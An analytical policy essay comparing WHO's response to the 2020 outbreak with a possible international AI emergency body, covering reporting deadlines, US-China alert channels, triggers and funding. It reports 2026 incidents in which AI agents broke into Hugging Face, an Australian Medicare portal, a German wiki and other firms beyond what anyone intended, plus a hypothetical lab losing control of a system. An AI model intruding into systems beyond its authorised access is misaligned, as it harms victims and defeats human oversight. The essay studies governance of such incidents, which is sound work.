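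Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents. For each one, they asked at which step it would have triggered an alarm and what evidence the assessor would have had at the time. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A group linked to China used Claude Code, a programming tool from the American company Anthropic, to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
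| Thousands of people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including children | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks largely on their own) | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospitalisations and deaths | Escalate |
| An AI agent researched and publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert |
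| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, alledgedly did not alert authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, funded influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news | Escalate |
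| A network linked to the GRU planted disinformation for AI developers to collect as training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues discarded the Israeli case at the second step, before considering how much harm it did. They don't propose an exemption for armed forces, but they defer to those in existing AI rules. If a real body did the same, it would never assess a powerful state's military use of AI, however many people died. The IHR have no such gap for disease, because a state must report an unusual outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

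The exemption is also hard to apply consistently. The GRU is part of Russia's armed forces, yet Gomez and colleagues escalated both campaigns linked to it. They evidently judged the campaigns by what the AI did, not by who used it. That would let a government argue that an embarrassing incident was a military matter.

Two of the other discarded cases resemble events in January 2020. The ricin case was discarded at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. WHO's Emergency Committee also held back for lack of evidence, whereas Tedros treated uncertainty as a reason for alarm over Ebola in 2026. In the OpenAI case, the company allegedly kept a warning to itself, much like the silence WHO's staff complained of in China. This did not count as an AI incident because AI did not cause the shooting.

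The criteria leave a lot to judgement. When Gomez and colleagues used the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. They escalated both after considering many small harms together, though they concede that their scale cannot add up harm across categories. They also acknowledge that other assessors might have reached different answers. A panel could split over such a case, just as the Emergency Committee did.

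Psychological harm would also be difficult for an emergency body to handle, because it has no first case and no end. The body would either be in permanent emergency over it or ignore it. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which accept some fraud as normal and act when losses exceed a set limit. That would require companies to agree on definitions and supply continuous figures, which they do not yet do.

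The test by Gomez and colleagues is less informative about concealment. They varied how much company data an assessor would have, but they used incidents that were already public. WHO had trouble getting the facts about the Wuhan outbreak, and good criteria would not have solved that problem.

### What exists today

Some governments already require AI companies to report incidents to them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the deadlines. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,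 which gives companies a reason to report that doesn't depend on praise.

China has listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan since February 2025. Its guidelines for companies that offer generative AI set out four levels of severity.

However, many of these duties begin late. Under California's law, according to Gomez and colleagues, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that would let a thief run a copy) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A similar health law would not require a laboratory to report a stolen smallpox sample until someone fell ill.

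Few governments have arrangements for passing such reports on to each other. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only six had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and seven had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. The conference is Chinese-led, and its report also leaves out military AI.

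The United Nations General Assembly has set terms for an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Their names suggest that the panel will assess evidence and the dialogue will be a forum for discussion, so neither would do the work of WHO's Emergency Committee. China has also proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A 2025 conference report presents this as a contribution to global governance, but its summary does not indicate that the organisation would handle emergencies.

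The nearest thing to an international alarm is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Chinese and US officials held a first AI dialogue that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the two governments agreed to set up the channel and continue the dialogue, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They later confirmed 27 November as the date of the next exchange, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

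US treasury secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. He said on 10 November that the US and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and would alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the alert channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

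In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. WHO's member states had settled the equivalent questions in the IHR before 2020, but China still supplied information late.

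### How AI incidents differ from outbreaks

In January 2020 the evidence was spread across hospitals, a private company and several laboratories, so one scientist could release the genome despite an order to keep quiet. Evidence of an AI incident may be held by a single company. Gomez and colleagues found that for most types of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger early, and the developer has the least reason to report it. The World Internet Conference also notes that outsiders can't easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has put its safeguards in place.

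Chinese officials knew more in January 2020 than they told WHO. An AI emergency body could also face a government that knows nothing about an AI accident at a company in its country, so even honest answers to the body's questions could be useless.

Outsiders can still detect some AI incidents. A company or ministry may notice that an intruder has broken into its computers. VOA's report mentions two such cases from 2026, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and, according to Australia, a government health portal. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors found the pattern in the GRU's campaigns, and Gomez and colleagues think that even perfect access to every developer's data would not have revealed it.

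But the source of an AI incident can be much harder to trace. A published genome is enough to identify a virus in a patient abroad, as it was in Bangkok. Nobody identified who was operating the agent that targeted a programmer, or which model it ran on. And if a model helps someone towards a biological weapon, the developer may be the only one able to see this before the weapon exists.

AI can also do harm faster than a virus. Infections in January 2020 doubled roughly every four days. At the peak of the Grok incident, users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, and the researchers who tested Moltbook reached its database in less than three minutes. Even a declaration as quick as the one over Ebola in 2026 would come too late for events like these. But a developer can switch off a model it controls, which nobody can do to a virus, so an early warning to that developer could achieve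 more than an early PHEIC did, unless someone has already copied the model.

A new disease can emerge almost anywhere, but only a few companies can build the most advanced AI, as Miotti observes. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States leads in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Gomez and colleagues chose ten incidents and escalated five, all of which involved American products or groups linked to China or Russia. They did not choose the ten at random, but the pattern is what one would expect. WHO deals mostly with outbreaks in countries that have little power over it, and can build up habits and a reputation there, whereas an AI body might face a great power in its first serious case.

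Funding would make this problem worse for an AI body. China, the state implicated in 2020, was not WHO's largest funder. Nobody has settled who would fund an AI body, but if it used WHO's formula for dues, the United States would owe 22% and China about 20%. The two states most likely to be implicated would then supply about two fifths of its income from dues.

### Keeping control dispersed

One possible lesson from 2020 is that powerful states will capture any central body, so the power to raise an alarm should stay with many separate institutions. The Trump administration takes a similar view of WHO and has turned to direct agreements with other countries instead. Its argument was about health, so applying it to AI is an inference. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails on AI because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that he would not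 welcome an international authority over it.

Both fields offer some evidence for spreading information-gathering across several organizations. An American newspaper, a laboratory in Shanghai and airport screening in Thailand revealed things about the new virus that WHO could not obtain by asking. Several independent groups also uncovered the GRU's campaigns.

But dispersal works badly when one company holds all the evidence, because a dozen watchdogs without access to it can see no more than one. It also relies on national authorities, and three quarters of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents. National regulators can also defer to a company, especially if their government regards it as a strategic asset. And "capture" is too strong a word for what happened at WHO, which also avoided criticising Japan, Italy and Britain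 in public.

### Giving the body more power and its own money

Others blame WHO's weakness. Benvenisti and the Independent Panel both thought it needed stronger powers to do its job, and the Panel also wanted members' dues to make up more of its funding. Miotti and Truby both want an AI institution that could get dangerous systems shut down. Miotti argues from the risk of human extinction and Truby from international law and the dangers of superintelligence, so treating WHO's troubles with China as support for their plans is an inference.

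The inference is reasonable when it comes to access. A body with the right to inspect a company's records would not have to flatter a government to see them, and secure funding would remove one reason to fear offending that government. The power to declare an emergency would add less, since Tedros already had it in January 2020.

It is much harder to see why states would agree. Even after a pandemic, WHO's members refused to let its experts in at short notice. Miotti asks governments to hand over the most advanced AI research altogether and let regulators halt whatever remains outside. Miotti cites 2023 polls in which 78% of respondents in Britain and the United States supported a "global watchdog" for powerful AI, but advocacy groups, including Miotti's own Control AI, published them. People who support a watchdog in principle might still oppose letting foreign officials stop an American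 company's work.

### Leaving it to the great powers

The United States and China may deal with each other directly rather than through a global body. Analysts who spoke to VOA did not expect them to negotiate comprehensive rules for AI, but thought they might set up a way to notify each other of incidents. McGuire thought the two countries might not be able to agree on much more than the limited results of the September summit. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, said both leaders should be told quickly of any incident affecting the systems that control nuclear weapons. These remarks were not about WHO, and the link is an inference from 2020, when China released information for its own reasons and WHO's requests seem to have made little difference.

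Trump and Xi have also begun to discuss military AI, which an emergency body would not cover if it followed existing exemptions. After they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described no way to check whether either side complies.

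China's official position, by contrast, is that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI globally. A foreign ministry spokesman said this when asked whether the bilateral dialogue with the United States was enough, and added that China was willing to keep talking to Washington as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A government can easily support both as long as the United Nations has no power to investigate it.

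Governments can also defer to each other when they deal directly. Trump praised China's transparency in January 2020, just as Tedros did. The AI dialogue may encourage the same deference because it takes place within the two countries' trade talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through remote computing, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A treasury secretary trying to save a tariff deal has a reason to play down an AI incident, or to exaggerate one if the talks are going badly.

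A channel between two governments also doesn't help other countries. Australia said that an American company's agent had broken into its health portal, but the agreement gives Australia no right to a warning from Washington. In January 2020, Thailand and other small countries could at least expect WHO to pass on what it learned about Wuhan, even if the information was late and incomplete.

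## How such a body would fare if the United States or China were implicated

In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI got into an Australian government website without permission, and the company took almost three months to tell the government. The breach is not known to have done much harm. But because no AI emergency body exists yet, this breach and a few other incidents from the same year are the closest thing to a test of how news of an AI incident gets from one country to another.

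### The Medicare breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent opened public and non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September and complained that the company had taken "way too long" to inform his government. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

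The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's message to 10 September, 84 days later (83 by Australian dates, because it was already 19 June there). China took about as long to notify WHO of SARS.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released at a senator's request. The table compares the dates in that sequence with the IHR.

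| Stage | IHR | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until those responsible know of it | No time limit | Up to 54 days |
| Assessing the event and notifying | 48 hours, then 24 hours | At least 29 days |
| Reading the notification | Contact points must be reachable at all times | Almost 36 hours |
| Telling the head of government's office | No time limit | Nine days after the notification |

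The first 54 days would not have broken the IHR, because the time limits start only when a report reaches the national authorities. The next 29 would have, because the IHR allow only three. The IHR bind governments, not companies, so if states copied them for AI, the three days would begin when OpenAI told the US government, and only national law could make the company report sooner.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had "wanted to understand more of the facts" first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. China's health commission gave a similar reason for holding back the genome in 2020. Kwon said OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

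OpenAI has since reported a breach faster. It told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours because it now monitors models in real time during training, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That happened the week before the hearing, when the company had a strong reason to report promptly.

Australia was slow too. OpenAI emailed an address for public reports of security problems, and the message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The agency that runs the portal had not noticed the intrusion, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

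### How other incidents came to light

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it was searching its records after an earlier scandal. On 21 July it announced that its software had hacked another technology firm during a test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026). The firm was the AI platform Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported that, according to people familiar with the investigation, OpenAI noticed the hack only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew of it.

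A week after OpenAI's announcement, an executive at another company, Modal Labs, disclosed that the agent had also broken into a Modal customer's assets. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI was then seeking US government approval to release its most powerful model. Seeking approval gives a company a reason to say little about such an incident, and the government has a reason not to ask about it if it wants the model released. There is no evidence that OpenAI or the government acted on these motives.

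In another case, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. By contrast, Anthropic itself revealed that its Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organisations during safety tests, as Braddish reported in *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*.

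These are only the known incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended, and it is still reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

### If the laboratory is American

Suppose governments have created an AI emergency body with the powers WHO had in January 2020. The United States and China both belong to it, and it has a director, a panel of outside experts and dues set by the United Nations formula. An AI laboratory then loses control of an unreleased system, which keeps running on computers abroad and disrupts services in several countries. The two versions of this scenario below are inferences from WHO's record and the incidents of 2026.

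If the AI laboratory involved is American, the victims may well be the first to notice that something has gone wrong, as happened at Hugging Face, but they would not know the cause. The laboratory could prevent detection by not checking its records. The US government might also know nothing, much as the head of China's disease control centre learned of the Wuhan outbreak from social media.

Once the company knew of the incident, it would have to tell the US government, which would have to tell the body. Either could stop the report. The company might fear for its next release, and the government could call the incident a military matter, which existing exemptions would probably allow. The body would then be notified late, as in 2020.

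Washington could also warn only Beijing, through the channel the two governments agreed on in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes each government's description of the channel. The White House says it is for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", while the Chinese State Council says it is for "AI incidents". Neither quoted sentence defines an incident, so each government could decide for itself what to report.

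To verify what had happened, the body would ask for the laboratory's records and get whatever Washington chose to send, as WHO did with Beijing. But official silence would be easier to get around in the United States, where employees might talk to reporters, as they did about the German wiki, and Congress could demand documents. The body might soon learn a good deal unofficially, but it could still repeat WHO's mistake of admitting in private that it lacked data while publicly praising the government, and perhaps also the company, responsible for supplying it.

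The United States could not veto a declaration, but as the largest payer of dues it could respond to one by withholding money. Many of the best-qualified experts would probably have worked for American AI companies or taken their money. Even without pressure from the White House, the panel could split, as WHO's did on 23 January 2020, and the director could wait for a consensus that the rules did not require.

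The company or the American authorities would have to shut the system down at its source, and other governments would have to deal with the copies on their own territory. The body might advise countries to disconnect the company's other services until the company showed they were safe. Washington would treat this as an attack on American trade, and foreign ministries, banks and hospitals that depended on the services would object too. The body might then discourage disconnection, as WHO discouraged travel restrictions, or recommend it and find that few governments complied. Governments' behaviour in February 2020 suggests that many would wait for damage at home before acting.

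### If the laboratory is Chinese

A Chinese laboratory would probably have more trouble hiding the incident from its government, which already lists AI security incidents in its national emergency plan. Local officials could still withhold the news, as officials in Wuhan did when they demanded secrecy from hospitals. Victims abroad would notice the effects as readily as in the American case, but tracing them to China could take much longer.

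Beijing could order the laboratory to report only to the central government, as the health commission did with virus research on 3 January 2020. Washington could not impose so complete a block. Beijing might still notify the body once foreign governments had proof, since denial would then gain it little. It released the news of the coronavirus and its genome in much the same circumstances.

Verification would be the weakest step. Chinese employees who leaked records would risk far more than American ones, so most independent evidence would come from abroad. American intelligence agencies would probably hold the best of it, and the body might have to judge accusations from China's main rival without seeing the data behind them. WHO faced the same problem over the origin of COVID-19. Beijing might eventually admit a team of experts, but on terms as limited as those of the Joint Mission.

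If China were implicated, both governments would put pressure on the director. China would owe about a fifth of the dues and could lobby friendly governments against a declaration. The United States would want a declaration quickly, perhaps before the evidence justified it, because it would support the American case for restricting China's access to chips. Giving way to Washington would be as deferential as giving way to Beijing. If the United States were implicated, China would have the same motive to exaggerate. WHO faced less of this two-sided pressure in January 2020, when Trump was still thanking Xi for his transparency.

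Beijing could probably shut down the laboratory faster than Washington could, given how quickly it sealed off Wuhan. The director would have good reason to praise that speed, but could easily go on to praise China's openness, as Tedros did. If Washington used the alarm to justify new trade restrictions, Chinese officials would have more to lose by reporting the next incident.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for Washington and Beijing to talk regularly before a crisis. That could help whichever country was implicated, because officials who know one another may distinguish an accident from an attack sooner. But it would not make either government tell anyone else what had happened.

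The body would probably learn more about an American incident than a Chinese one, but face worse consequences for acting on what it learned. A design that improves only its access to information or only its independence would therefore suit one case better than the other.

### Fixed triggers or a director's judgement

With a fixed trigger, the director would not have to choose whether to offend a great power. Gomez and colleagues, whose criteria include loss of developer control, argue that raising an alarm before anyone has proved harm is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The hypothetical case meets all three conditions. Such a trigger would have stopped a divided panel from delaying the alarm in either country.

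Somebody would still have to establish that the laboratory had lost control, and the laboratory could deny it. A broad trigger would also produce many false alarms. If the body had declared a separate international emergency for each of the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI contacted, governments would soon have stopped listening. Critics complained about WHO after just one emergency, the 2009 influenza pandemic, proved mild.

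Waiting for harm has the opposite fault. The European Union's AI Act usually requires companies to report an incident only after it has done harm. The Medicare breach fell far below one of the thresholds in California's law, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes another kind of trigger for the United States. Before releasing an advanced system, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger. The company would then have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in that argument. This could catch dangers that nobody had thought to list. But the company would write the claims itself, and might write them loosely. The plan also covers only publicly released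 systems, so it would have missed both the agent in the Medicare breach and the system in the hypothetical case. Ortega notes, however, that the same method could in principle cover internal use.

The best compromise is probably to notify all member governments confidentially when a fixed trigger is met, and to let the director decide whether to declare a public emergency. A mistaken notice would waste some of officials' time, but a mistaken emergency declaration could shut down services that people rely on. The director could still defer to the United States or China by not declaring an emergency, but other governments would already know about the incident.

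### Companies, whistleblowers or outside detection

Companies usually hold the best evidence, and in Australia they can currently withhold it. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the country's parliament that notifying was voluntary. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised to make reporting mandatory, with legislation to follow in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review behind his promise asks officials only to "consider" reporting deadlines and sets no starting date.

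A duty to report works better if companies aren't punished on the basis of their own honest reports. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says an Australian parliamentary committee has proposed barring regulators from imposing penalties based on certain compulsory reports, though they could still investigate independently. Aviation investigators follow a similar no-blame principle. The drawback is that a careless company may escape punishment by reporting its mistakes in time.

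The committee also wants evaluators inside AI laboratories, with "employee-like access" to their systems. Laboratories abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of government AI safety institutes. If the United States were implicated, an evaluator who answered to the body could tell it within hours what Washington might take weeks to send, but one from an American institute would answer to Washington. Beijing would be unlikely to admit either kind of evaluator to a Chinese laboratory, and any evaluator who stayed long enough could grow too friendly with the company or sell its secrets.

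Whistleblowers would help mainly if the United States were implicated. The body could give them a protected way to report, but it could not protect someone in China from the Chinese authorities, and encouraging people there to come forward might be irresponsible. Some tips would be mistaken or malicious, so the body would need experts to identify them.

Outside detection would work whether the United States or China were implicated, because it doesn't depend on either government's consent. But it also has the worst blind spots. The Australian agency failed to notice an intrusion into its own portal for 12 weeks, and an analyst who does see the damage may blame the wrong company or country. A false public accusation against either country could destroy a young institution.

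No single source of evidence is enough, but one can lead investigators to another. The discovery at Hugging Face in July led to OpenAI's search, which found the Medicare breach in August. A body that collected reports from victims in many countries could ask companies much more precise questions than WHO could ask China in the first week of its response.

### Publishing without the state's consent

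A right to publish would be most useful to the body if China were implicated, because fewer people would leak what the body knew. It could tell every government that it had asked Beijing for records and had not received them, as WHO could have done in January 2020. If the United States were implicated, newspapers might already have the story, but small countries would still want an independent account.

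The right carries two risks. An implicated state that expected publicity might share less information next time, although Beijing and Washington could share very little anyway. Publishing technical details could also help criminals repeat the intrusion before the victims had repaired their systems. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. To limit the second risk, the body could immediately publish that an incident had occurred, whom it affected and what remained unknown, but withhold the technical details until the victims were safe.

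### Guaranteed dues or an endowment

Secure funding would matter more if the United States were implicated than if China were, because Washington has shown that it will stop paying a body that displeases it. China's influence over WHO in 2020 did not come mainly from money.

No treaty can guarantee that states will pay their dues, as the American debt to WHO shows. The founders could reduce the risk by collecting several years' dues in advance, so that a state angry about one declaration could not cut the next year's budget. The state could still refuse the next instalment, and the director might be reluctant to offend it as the due date approached.

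An endowment would give the body an income that no member could stop. It would have to be large, since a budget of $100 million a year requires $2.5 billion at a yield of 4%. The most likely donors are the United States, China and the AI companies, who could demand favours before giving the money, even if they couldn't afterwards. The income would not rise in an emergency. Members could also no longer discipline a wasteful or biased director by withholding money, so they would need another way to remove one.

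### A second body that can warn

A separate regional body could make it embarrassing for the global body to stay silent, as Africa CDC can for WHO. It would be most useful if its members had no leading AI laboratories and therefore little reason to protect one. Such a body in Asia or Europe could warn its members while the director was still waiting for Washington or Beijing.

But two bodies that depend on the same company's records can make the same mistakes. If they disagree, governments may believe whichever suits them. The United States and China might also each sponsor a body, and then every warning would look like an accusation by the other side. To avoid these problems, the second body would need its own contacts with victims and independent researchers, its own funding, and the right to warn without the first body's permission. This would cost more and make false alarms more likely.

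### Only a warning, or the power to command

A body that can only warn is easier to create, since governments have consistently refused to give WHO more power than that. Its mistakes are also less dangerous. A false warning wastes effort and damages the body's reputation, while a mistaken order to shut down a widely used system could stop hospitals and banks from working. A government that captured a body that cannot give orders would gain only its silence or praise, though the silence could be harmful, as January 2020 suggests.

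The weakness is that others may ignore the warning. In both versions of the hypothetical case, the laboratory and its government could keep the system running for days after the alarm. Gomez and colleagues divide recovery from such an incident into separate tasks, including containing it, restoring control, and repairing the technical and social damage. A warning can hasten the first two, but others have to carry them out.

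A power to shut systems down would close that gap if the body knew enough to use it and the implicated state obeyed, but neither is likely at first. The American and Chinese governments control the buildings, staff and electricity, so an order against a laboratory in either country would need that government's help. The order might work very well against a laboratory in a weaker country, so the body could end up strict with small states and deferential to the two that matter most for AI.

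Governments and companies would also have reason to seek influence over a body that could give orders. Whoever influenced its director could halt a rival's research, delay a competitor's product or exempt a favoured company, and could present each decision as a matter of safety. Courts or a vote of members could check this, but any check takes time that a fast-moving incident might not allow. WHO's members left its director free to praise a government that was withholding data. It would therefore be safer to start by giving the new body strong rights to information, and to let it give orders only after it has shown that it can use those rights against a powerful state.
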